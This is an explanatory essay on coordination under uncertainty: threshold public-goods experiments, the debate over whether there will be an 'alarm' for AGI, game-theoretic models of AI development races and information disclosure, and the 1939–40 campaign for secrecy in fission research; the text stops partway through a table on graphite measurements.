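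When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, this reasoning failed. If all ten players had bought their cheap chips, making 100, one more chip would have cost €1 and reduced the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction would have been worth €0.15 to each player, and each would also have received the ordinary €0.05 payment. The group would have gained €2 from the chip, but its buyer would have got back only €0.20. Players would have gone home with €16 each if none of them had bought any chips, and with €30 each and no risk of catastrophe if they had all bought every chip they could.

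Eight of ten groups avoided catastrophe when they knew both the threshold and the size of the loss. All ten did when they knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. When the threshold was uncertain, none of the twenty groups avoided catastrophe, whether or not they knew the size of the loss. Sixteen of them bought so few chips that catastrophe was certain.

The players with an uncertain threshold understood that they needed to do more. On average they proposed about 166 chips, compared with 152 in the simplest treatment, but they bought only 77, while players in the simplest treatment bought 151. Roughly four in five bought fewer chips than they had pledged. When the threshold was known, 98% bought at least as many as they had pledged, and the two groups that failed did so because one person in each bought far fewer than they had pledged.

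Partial knowledge of the threshold helped groups little. In Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, every group still failed when the range was narrowed to between 140 and 160 chips. At 145 to 155, four in ten succeeded. Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a late warning could help groups that started out uncertain. Their players at first knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. Without a warning, three in ten groups collected at least $120, the average threshold. Seven in ten did so when they learned halfway through that the threshold was between $108 and $132, but only four in ten did so after a vaguer warning. With ten groups in each treatment, even the difference between three and seven could be due to chance.

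### Does AI danger have a threshold?

Nobody knows at what level of capability an AI system would become too dangerous to control, or whether there is one such level. Different systems might be dangerous in different ways, and the same system might be safe in one company's hands but not in another's. These experiments suggest that such uncertainty makes it harder to negotiate effective limits. Governments might agree that AI must not go too far, announce ambitious limits and then do less than they promised, as the players did.

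A rule can set a precise limit. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. People can agree on such a number, much as more than half of the players in the simplest treatment of the 2012 experiment settled on exactly fifteen chips. But a company that exceeds the limit doesn't immediately suffer any serious harm. The players kept their word because they would have lost €15 otherwise, so a limit set by a rule needs an equivalent penalty.

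Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that treaties can make joining better for each country if the others join. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did this by restricting trade with countries outside the agreement. This approach doesn't depend on scientists finding the exact point of danger, but it does require enough countries willing to restrict trade with the rest.

AI also differs from the experiments in ways that make coordination harder. In the games, a generous player could buy extra chips to make up for a selfish one, but AI developers can't make up for each other if a single one could cause the catastrophe. The players also knew that missing the threshold would lose them money. Uncertainty about the amount didn't hinder coordination because even the smallest loss, €10, was larger than the €6 cost of a fair share. By contrast, many people who oppose limits on AI think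 the loss would be close to zero.

Research that located a real threshold would be valuable but might also encourage companies to go right up to it. In the Australian experiment, groups that received the precise warning could have made themselves completely safe by collecting $132. Only two in ten did, though most reached $120. An AI company that knew roughly where the danger began might likewise stop at the most probable point and leave no margin for error.

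### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Some information makes agreement harder even when it is true and everyone has it. Jack Hirshleifer gave the classic explanation in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971). People can insure each other against a loss only while they don't know who will suffer it. Once everyone knows whose house will burn down, the other homeowners have no reason to insure its owner.

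The same applies to sharing the benefits of a powerful technology. Suppose two countries each have a 50% chance of winning a prize of 100, and the loser gets nothing. Suppose also that each country values an amount at its square root, so extra wealth matters less the more it already has. A guaranteed 50 is then worth about 7.1 to each country, while the gamble is worth 0.5 × 10, or 5, the same as a guaranteed 25. Both countries would therefore gladly agree to split the prize.

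If a reliable forecast then reveals the winner, that country has no reason to sign. A less certain forecast does less damage. A country with a 90% chance of winning values the gamble at 9, the same as a guaranteed 81, so it will reject an equal split but accept a share above 81. Its rival values its own 10% chance at only 1 and would accept almost any share, so they can still make a deal, but a very unequal one. Once one side's chance of winning rises above about 71%, it will no longer accept an equal split.

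Bostrom applied this kind of reasoning in *Superintelligence* (2014), suggesting that companies could commit early to sharing any profits above some enormous sum. An early promise would cost each company little, because it would be unlikely to earn that much. If they waited until one company was clearly about to earn it, that company would have much more to lose by promising.

This doesn't show that companies should hide their progress. If only the leader knows that it is ahead, it will still refuse an equal split, and others may suspect that any company offering an equal split expects to lose. Secrecy preserves the bargain only if the leader doesn't know its own position either, which becomes less likely as the technology develops, so it is better to negotiate early. The argument also matters less if the main danger is a catastrophe that would harm the winner too, because the leader then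 has less reason to refuse limits, even if it knows it will win.

### When everyone relies on the same signal

People who want to coordinate have a reason to give public information more weight than its accuracy justifies. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin's *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) models people who each try to judge the true situation correctly and to act as others do. Each person sees a private signal and a public signal that everyone shares. They give the public signal extra weight because it helps them predict what others will do as well as what is true.

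If α is the precision of the public signal, β the precision of each private signal, and *r* (between 0 and 1) the importance people attach to matching others, the weight on the public signal is

α / (α + (1 − *r*)β).

Someone who cared only about the truth would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). If the signals are equally precise and *r* is one half, the public signal gets a weight of two thirds instead of the accurate one half. If a famous forecast puts a dangerous capability in 2040 and an expert's own research points to 2030, the best estimate from both is 2035, but the expert will plan for about 2037.

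When shared information is wrong, everyone makes the same mistake, and private knowledge that could have corrected it has less influence. A widely reported AI accident might similarly lead companies and governments to guard against a repeat and neglect dangers that specialists consider more serious.

Morris and Shin's model is a weaker argument against publicity than it first appears, and it gives a better reason to make public warnings accurate than to withhold them. In the model, a more precise public signal does harm only when α/β is less than (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*), which is never more than one eighth. The economist Lars Svensson pointed out in 2006 that private information would therefore have to be at least eight times as precise as public information for this to happen. The model also assumes that society gains nothing when people match each other's actions. When the aim is for rivals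 to hold back together, matching is most of the benefit, and it may be worth some loss of accuracy.

### Will there be an alarm?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no public event would create common knowledge of the danger from AI. People might otherwise reasonably wait for such an event before acting. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, announced the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter*.

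Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody did. Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks that people in such a room are afraid of looking foolish, so they act calm and mistake each other's acting for real calm. On this account, a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but the alarm creates common knowledge that leaving won't be embarrassing.

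Yudkowsky expected every sign of approaching AGI to be ambiguous, like smoke without a fire alarm. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought. Sceptics can always interpret the next achievement the same way. People also can't rely on experts to recognise when a breakthrough is close. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939, three years before he oversaw a uranium chain reaction, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain one. Yudkowsky therefore concluded that there would never be a time before AGI when everyone could see that alarm was socially acceptable.

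Katja Grace (2021), who leads the research project AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* that people don't usually escape danger this way, even in fires. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, a real fire alarm was also ringing, and the person surrounded by actors still stayed in the room. If people sometimes ignore alarms, nobody who hears one can be sure that everyone else sees it as a reason to leave, so an alarm can't reliably create the common knowledge Yudkowsky described.

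Grace accepted that embarrassment makes people too slow to respond to danger, but denied that it paralyses them until some decisive event. Usually the evidence builds up, a few people risk looking foolish, and they make it easier for others to speak. In genetic engineering, for example, a few scientists worried about certain experiments, and their concern spread despite opposition from colleagues until researchers met at Asilomar to discuss limits. Fear of damage to the ozone layer grew similarly before an official American report in 1976 prompted national bans on the chemicals responsible. Grace admitted that this gradual process might not be good enough for AI.

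Later events favour Grace on the question of embarrassment. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which made it clear that respectable people in the field voiced such fears. But making it acceptable to express alarm doesn't settle what anyone should do about it. Yudkowsky had also predicted that experts would go on disagreeing about how close the danger was, and the signatories' companies continued to build more powerful systems.

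Grace's most practical point was that people build fire alarms. Someone decides in advance how much smoke should set one off, and an institution such as a university requires everyone to leave when it rings. People can then leave because the rules say so, without having to admit that they are afraid. The person who writes the rule doesn't look frightened either, because there is no fire yet. Governments could agree now on which test results would require companies to stop training a system, before anyone knows whose system will fail first. A university can discipline students who stay inside, but rival governments have no such authority above them. They would therefore also have to agree on how to check each other's tests and what to do about a country that ignored the result.

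## Does knowing rivals' progress calm a race or make it worse?

Governments that check each other's tests also find out who is ahead. A country that learns it has a comfortable lead can be careful without much risk of losing, while one that learns a rival is just behind may drop its precautions to stay in front. Researchers have built mathematical models of technology races to work out which effect is stronger. In these races, competitors try to build a technology first, and cutting safety raises their chance of winning.

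### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

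A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* (enmity) is how much the team loses when a rival succeeds instead. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The value of *µ* sets how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If *µ* is 0.5, this gain outweighs the largest possible difference in capability, but if *µ* is 10, it offsets only a tenth of that difference.

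Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium at each of three levels of knowledge. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choices.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and its expected payoff rises by ε*se*/*µ*. But its own victory is now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

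If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, then stronger teams take more precautions, because they are likely to win anyway. Each team chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is the enmity between them. The strongest team always wins, so the danger comes from races in which even the strongest team is weak.

When every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap between the top two, Δ, matters. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ at best. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up, which therefore gains nothing by overtaking if *se* is no larger than Δ. The leader can choose safety as high as Δ/*e* without being overtaken, which means that a leader with a narrow lead has to take large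 risks to keep it.

The table gives the results, with *K* standing for *en* − *e* + 1. Safety never goes above 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *µ*/(*en*) | 1 − *µ*/(*en*) if *µ* < *en*, otherwise 0 |
| Only their own | *x*/*K* | 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)*K*) if *µ* < *K*, otherwise *K*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) |
| Everyone's | Δ/*e* | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if *µ* < *e*, otherwise the same plus (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) |

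### More knowledge, more danger?

According to the paper's abstract, the danger grows the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. The formulas don't always agree.

| Race | Nobody's capability known | Only their own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Three teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 33% | 50% | 53% |

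When two teams are bitter enemies and capability matters a lot, the more they know about where they stand, the more likely a disaster is. But when enmity and the importance of capability (*µ*) are both 0.5, telling both teams where they stand lowers the risk from 78% to 67%. A leader that knows it is far ahead takes precautions it wouldn't dare take if it had to guess its rival's strength.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged in the body of the paper that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when *µ* and *e* are low. Comparing the formulas shows that this exception is broader than "low" suggests. Public knowledge is safer for any number of teams whenever *e* is below 1 and *µ* is below *e*. With two teams and an enmity (*e*) of 0.5, it stays safer until *µ* reaches about 1.7.

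At higher values of *µ*, private knowledge becomes safer than public knowledge. With private knowledge, a disaster is likely only if every team is weak, and the chance of that falls with *µ*ⁿ. With public knowledge, the danger comes from the two leading teams being close in capability, and the chance of that falls only with *µ*. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested encouraging teams to share information about their capabilities when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it private otherwise. They added that secrecy can interfere with building the trust teams may need to reach an agreement.

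Ignorance is the safest state in every case, but policy can't bring it about because it requires teams not to know their own capabilities. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this state, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. A company that has spent years building and testing AI systems can't go back to not knowing, so the practical choice is between private and public knowledge.

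The third row of the table shows that adding a third team raises the risk at every level of knowledge. If nobody knows anyone's capability, the risk rises from zero to 33%. Publicity that attracts a new competitor can therefore do as much damage as publicity that reveals who is ahead. More teams don't always add danger, though, because when teams know only their own capabilities and *µ* is high, a larger field makes it less likely that the winner will be weak and reckless.

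### When the stronger side can lose

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Two evenly matched teams therefore have a strong incentive to cut corners, since even a slight cut decides the race. Real research depends partly on luck, so a team that is slightly behind may still finish first.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to a race between two countries. Each country's performance, *k*, is still its capability minus its safety, but performance now determines only the odds:

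P(country 1 wins) = exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

The number *m* is the race's decisiveness, meaning how likely a small lead in performance is to win it. At *m* = 0, chance alone decides the winner. A country whose performance is 0.1 better than its rival's wins 52% of the time at *m* = 1, 65% at *m* = 6 and 88% at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, as in the earlier model.

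In this model, revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. If countries learn that they are far apart, the leader has room to take precautions and the laggard has little reason to take risks. If they learn that they are close, however, they may cut safety to get ahead. Decisiveness affects the balance mainly by changing what close rivals do. As decisiveness falls and luck matters more, a small cut in safety improves a country's odds by less, so evenly matched countries that know each other's capabilities quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak countries taking risks, and they respond less to a change in decisiveness.

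With enmity at 0.9 and *µ* at 1.44, private knowledge is more dangerous than public knowledge when *m*, the decisiveness of the race, is below 6, and the reverse is true above 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore concluded that public knowledge is riskier only in highly decisive races.

A race at *m* = 6 is already quite one-sided. The average gap in capability between the two countries is 0.48, and a country with that lead wins about 95% of the time if both take equal precautions. So public knowledge can be safer even when the stronger country is the clear favourite. But the switch at *m* = 6 applies only to those values of enmity and *µ*. For the same values, the earlier model's formulas give a risk of about 49% whether knowledge is private or public.

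Nobody has measured *m* for a real technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest *m* is low when researchers are still searching for a method, and high when a technology improves on an existing one or when people feel sure of the remaining steps. They cite the American atomic bomb project as a race that became more decisive as the physics became clearer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 both relied on reinforcement learning, which suggests that companies were no longer searching blindly for a method by 2025, but this isn't enough to estimate *m*.

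Disclosure can change *m*. News that a method works makes rivals surer of what they need to do, so it may move the race from the range where knowing rivals' positions reduces the danger to the range where such knowledge increases the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that exaggerated claims about how quickly and surely progress will come could also add to the danger, because countries act on how decisive they believe the race to be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar function for the odds of winning, in which technological uncertainty reduces the advantage a country gains by racing while its rival pauses.

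### Missiles and satellites

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated their results with past races, including the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in building long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were producing them like sausages. The United States hurried to build its own, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented a dangerous race.

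This example is less convincing than it looks. Khrushchev was bluffing, so Americans were responding to a false public claim as well as to a lack of information, but competitors in the model can't lie. The United States also evidently kept building missiles after learning in 1961 that it was ahead, and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 had the opposite effect. The American government had underestimated Soviet progress and given its own satellite programme low priority. When the launch showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, President Eisenhower sped the programme up, and the first American satellite followed four months later. The two examples show that both reactions can happen, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate the model, so the examples don't test whether its predictions are usually right.

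In an online summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues also pointed out that leading AI companies regularly published results on capabilities and still invested significantly in safety, contrary to what the 2013 model predicts. That is weak evidence too, because nobody knows how much the companies would have invested if they could not have seen each other's progress. The researchers also warned readers against changing their minds too much because of any one model, including their own.

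### When the loser can also cause a disaster

So far only the winner's precautions have mattered. In practice, a company that is behind may also run dangerous experiments, and an accident there could harm everyone before the leader finishes. Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for this by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's safety, with weight *γ*, and the loser's, with weight 1 − *γ*.

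The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share grows, whatever the countries know about each other. When the loser gets a share, part of the benefit of each country's precautions goes to its rival, because the precautions also make the rival's victory safer. A country that dislikes its rival places little value on that benefit and so takes fewer precautions.

When neither country knows any capabilities, the safety each chooses is multiplied by *γ* + (1 − *γ*)(1 − *e*), where *γ* is the weight on the winner's precautions and *e* is enmity. With enmity at 0.9 and equal weights on the winner's and loser's precautions, this is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.55. Countries that were already cutting corners would choose 45% less safety than if only the winner's precautions counted. Knowing who is ahead doesn't remove this problem, since a careful leader can still suffer from the laggard's accident.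 Emery-Xu and colleagues suggested that sharing safety knowledge with the leading developers could help, because strong competitors as well as weak ones then have an incentive to neglect safety.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

In both models, the competitors choose their precautions once and can't make a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a paper still marked as preliminary, models a longer contest in which a leader can offer some of its discoveries to a laggard that agrees to stop competing. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't using it to build weapons.

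The model has two countries, one of which starts some number of discoveries ahead. In each period, either country can pay for research. In one worked example, research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough that ends the race, so a leader researching alone would need 25 periods on average to make the breakthrough. Research can also cause accidents that harm both countries. Once one country makes the breakthrough, it gains 1 in every later period and the other loses 4.

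Under the deal, the laggard stops its own research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard does any research, both race from then on. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets a steady supply of useful technology without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer accidents, since only the leader is trying untested technology.

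In this example, the deal works only when the gap is two discoveries. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. At three or more, the leader prefers to race because it will probably win without giving anything away. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. With other values, the deal works over a wider range of gaps or at no gap.

High stakes can make cooperation possible. If the penalty for losing the race is 1 per period instead of 4, the deal fails whatever the gap between leader and laggard, because the leader no longer fears losing enough to share. When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a deal may be unnecessary, since a laggard that is far enough behind gives up on its own.

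The range of workable gaps gives countries a reason to find out where they stand. A leader that overestimates its lead, or a laggard that thinks it is closer than it is, may refuse a deal that would have benefited it. But the number of discoveries between two countries is clear only in the model. Stafford and Trager left open how real negotiators would measure it, though they suggested that the leader could hand over everything it had found up to a certain date, or that the parties could agree on a schedule of milestones.

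A leader could also pay the laggard to stop. But the gap would then grow until the laggard was too far behind to threaten the leader, and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that expects this won't agree to the deal, or will leave it while it can still compete. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

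Stafford and Trager also found that the deal can survive when one side can't check what the other is doing. If the leader can't see whether the laggard is researching, the laggard may still keep to the deal when the breakthrough is probably far away or accidents are likely or severe. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can keep the deal going by sharing one at regular intervals. This arrangement may collapse even if nobody cheats, because an unlucky leader can run out of discoveries to share, and the laggard can't tell whether the leader has run out or is withholding them.

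Stafford and Trager's historical example is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered countries help with civilian nuclear technology if they gave up nuclear weapons. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons and only nine have, though alliances and security guarantees also contributed to this restraint. Some studies they cite found that countries that received civilian assistance were more likely to pursue weapons later. Knowledge given to a country as a reward for not building a technology can therefore still help the country build it.

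*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, examines what happens if a laggard catches up. When the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up, so helping it adds to the danger. When the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is already close, the laggard cuts corners to gain an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. So whether technical help to a laggard is dangerous depends on what the laggard would do without it.

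### Knowing the score and knowing the method

In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, competitors gain only strategic information about capabilities, which are fixed before the race starts. A competitor that learns it is behind can take fewer precautions, but it can't copy the leader's method, hire more researchers or switch to an approach that the leader has shown to work. The models therefore help explain how strategic information affects caution, but they can't show how much sooner a discovery would come as a result.

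Under the deal in Stafford and Trager's model, the leader gives the laggard technical knowledge, but only from older discoveries, and sharing doesn't change how fast the leader makes new ones. Since the laggard also stops its own research, the deal can delay the breakthrough but can't bring it forward. Stafford and Trager also distinguish knowing one's position in the race from knowing what it takes to build the technology. They argue that information does harm in the 2013 model because teams know exactly what they must do to beat each other, and that this described AI research poorly while nobody knew what the final system would require.

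*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which publication can affect how fast companies move. The model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making their systems more capable. Safety researchers learn more over time, which makes the companies safer, so moving quickly adds to the danger.

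Each company compares the benefit of another month's delay with its cost. A common rule for all the companies would accept the delay if it reduced the accumulated hazard by at least *r*, the monthly rate at which the companies discount future profits. A racing company demands a reduction of at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of companies, *κ* is how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning the commercial prize, and *π* is the prize's share of the total value at stake. The first term is larger than *r* because each company counts only its own share of the harm its speed adds. The second is the advantage it hopes to take from its rivals. With three companies, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the racing company demands 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%, before it will wait another month.

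Racing companies get through the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while companies under a common rule take 69 months with a 6% chance. Gan found that if every company immediately published everything it learned about improving capabilities, they would choose the slower pace even without a rule. No company could get ahead by doing more research, and each would have to take into account all the danger its research added.

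These figures depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose *κ* so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research. Under the common rule they spend 0.06%, so the research nearly stops.

The result also depends on companies cutting their research almost to nothing once they can no longer gain a lead. If they instead kept using half their computing power for research, shared all their findings and never duplicated each other's work, Gan's formula for arrival dates would give about 12.5 months rather than 18. Publication would have removed a reason to race, but the companies would finish sooner because they were helping each other. Openness slows this race only if it reduces the companies' effort by more than it increases what each can achieve.

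Gan lists several reasons why real publication would fall short of the ideal. If companies publish late, the first to make a discovery still gets a head start, and if they keep some research private, they can still gain an advantage from it. The model also leaves out foreign competitors, who could read the published work without publishing their own. A company that published its research while others did not would therefore give its rivals technical help and get little of the protection described by the result.

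Sharing safety knowledge also has a drawback in this model, because the racing companies respond by speeding up. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept their original speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66% and about a quarter of the benefit is lost.

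### Seeing a rival stop

Information can also change a race's speed by letting rivals see each other slow down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep developing a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time the additional danger outweighs the additional profit, provided that point ever comes. If news of a stop travels too slowly, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is certain if the firms follow it. This happens because a firm that stops alone falls behind while its unaware rival keeps endangering both.

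When firms are unsure whether their rival would ever stop, a partial improvement in transparency can be worse than none. At an intermediate level of trust, hearing sooner that a rival has stopped can make waiting more attractive, because a firm can let the other stop first and then quickly follow. This can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped immediately. If detection becomes faster still, the equilibrium returns, because a firm that stops can rely on its rival finding out soon and stopping too.

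In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can slow down, pause and restart. Safety advances at a fixed rate, and the danger begins when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety. Each firm deploys its newest systems after a delay, and its rival can't see them until then, so a firm that breaks an agreement to keep to the safe pace can build a lead before its rival notices.

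If the danger from racing is low, the two firms won't keep to the safe pace, however quickly they learn of each other's progress. If it is high enough, they can keep to it however long that news takes, because neither wants to risk the disaster. In a range between these, they can keep to it only if the delay is short enough. The firms need to know only how far each other's systems have advanced, not how they work. Even prompt disclosure doesn't guarantee restraint, because both firms racing is also an equilibrium, whatever the delay. As in the stag hunt, each may race because it expects the other to.

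## What happened when physicists and biologists faced this choice?

The competitors in these models all know they are in a race, but in early 1939, most of the physicists who could have started one doubted that there was anything to race for. They had just learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it, a process called fission. If each split released enough new neutrons to split other nuclei, the resulting chain reaction might power or destroy a city.

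### Szilard's appeal for silence

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* traces his campaign through letters, telegrams and interviews. Leading British physicists thought, correctly, that the chain reaction Szilard then imagined would not work, and they found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

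In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep fission research secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, since it would probably never happen, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

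In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris laboratory was one of the few that could detect the neutrons. He warned that the neutrons might make extremely dangerous bombs possible, and said he would send a telegram if American physicists agreed on any steps. Fermi wrote to Paris two days later and didn't mention secrecy. When no telegram came, the French team supposed that Szilard had given up on secrecy, and in March it reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

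Szilard and Fermi had just found the same thing in New York. Fermi disliked keeping it secret but accepted the majority's wish, and the group asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold its papers. At the end of March, Szilard and the physicist Victor Weisskopf telegraphed a plan to Paris. Physicists would still submit papers, to establish who had found what first, but journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a team in Washington promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States, went along with it although he doubted that fission could make a devastating bomb.

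Joliot-Curie and his colleagues refused. They believed in open science, and they doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented agreement promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If they stayed silent and somebody else published, they might lose the credit, and with it the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They expected power stations long before bombs, because they thought a bomb would take tons of natural uranium. They also thought the manuscripts would leak to Germany and the Soviet Union anyway, and a misleading American news release had led them to believe the important facts were already public.

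The French were in a position close to the stag hunt described earlier. Almost everyone else had agreed to hold back, but they had little reason to believe it. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have made the plan more plausible to them.

On 22 April *Nature* published the French team's next paper, which estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government and begin experiments. In Germany, scientists wrote separately to the education ministry and the war office. Weart concludes that the French results set off official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

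The French had less of an excuse than Columbia's matching result suggests, because only these two groups were doing experiments of this kind, and Columbia was willing to stay silent. If Paris had agreed, the number might have stayed out of print for some time. But German chemists had discovered fission, and German physicists could have measured the neutrons themselves, so silence would probably have gained months rather than years.

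Szilard's plan also wasn't coordination in the sense used here, because it aimed to keep knowledge from the dictatorships, which had no part in the agreement. It might have delayed a German bomb, but it didn't restrict the United States from building one.

Scientists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission once the war began in September 1939, but Americans continued. Szilard withheld a paper on how a reactor would work and persuaded a few colleagues to withhold theirs. One colleague, Louis Turner, had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. In June 1940, two Berkeley physicists published the first step of that route because they hadn't seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested.

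That month Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled what American physicists published about it, without government involvement. He planned to publish the papers eventually with their original dates so that nobody would lose credit, which answered one of the French objections. But it took the fall of France to win people over. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier.

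### Did the withheld papers delay a German bomb?

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and his colleague Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, which meant that graphite, a form of carbon, might work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague eventually asked him to keep it secret. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans relied on heavy water instead, and never got enough of it.

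Weart suggested in 1976 that publishing Fermi's number might conceivably have changed the course of the war. If so, the case would be an unusually clear success for secrecy, since a few people withheld one number and the enemy then got it wrong.

Park, Herzele and Koeth dispute this account in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). They recalculated the wartime results using modern data. Both sides had used the same wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, which made their neutron absorption figures about 20% too high.

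| Material | Wartime figure (millibarns) | Corrected figure (millibarns) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure carbon | 3.0 (Fermi, 1940), 7.5 (Bothe, 1941) | 3.2 |
| Best American graphite, 1942 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| German graphite that Bothe tested | 9.2 | 7.7 |

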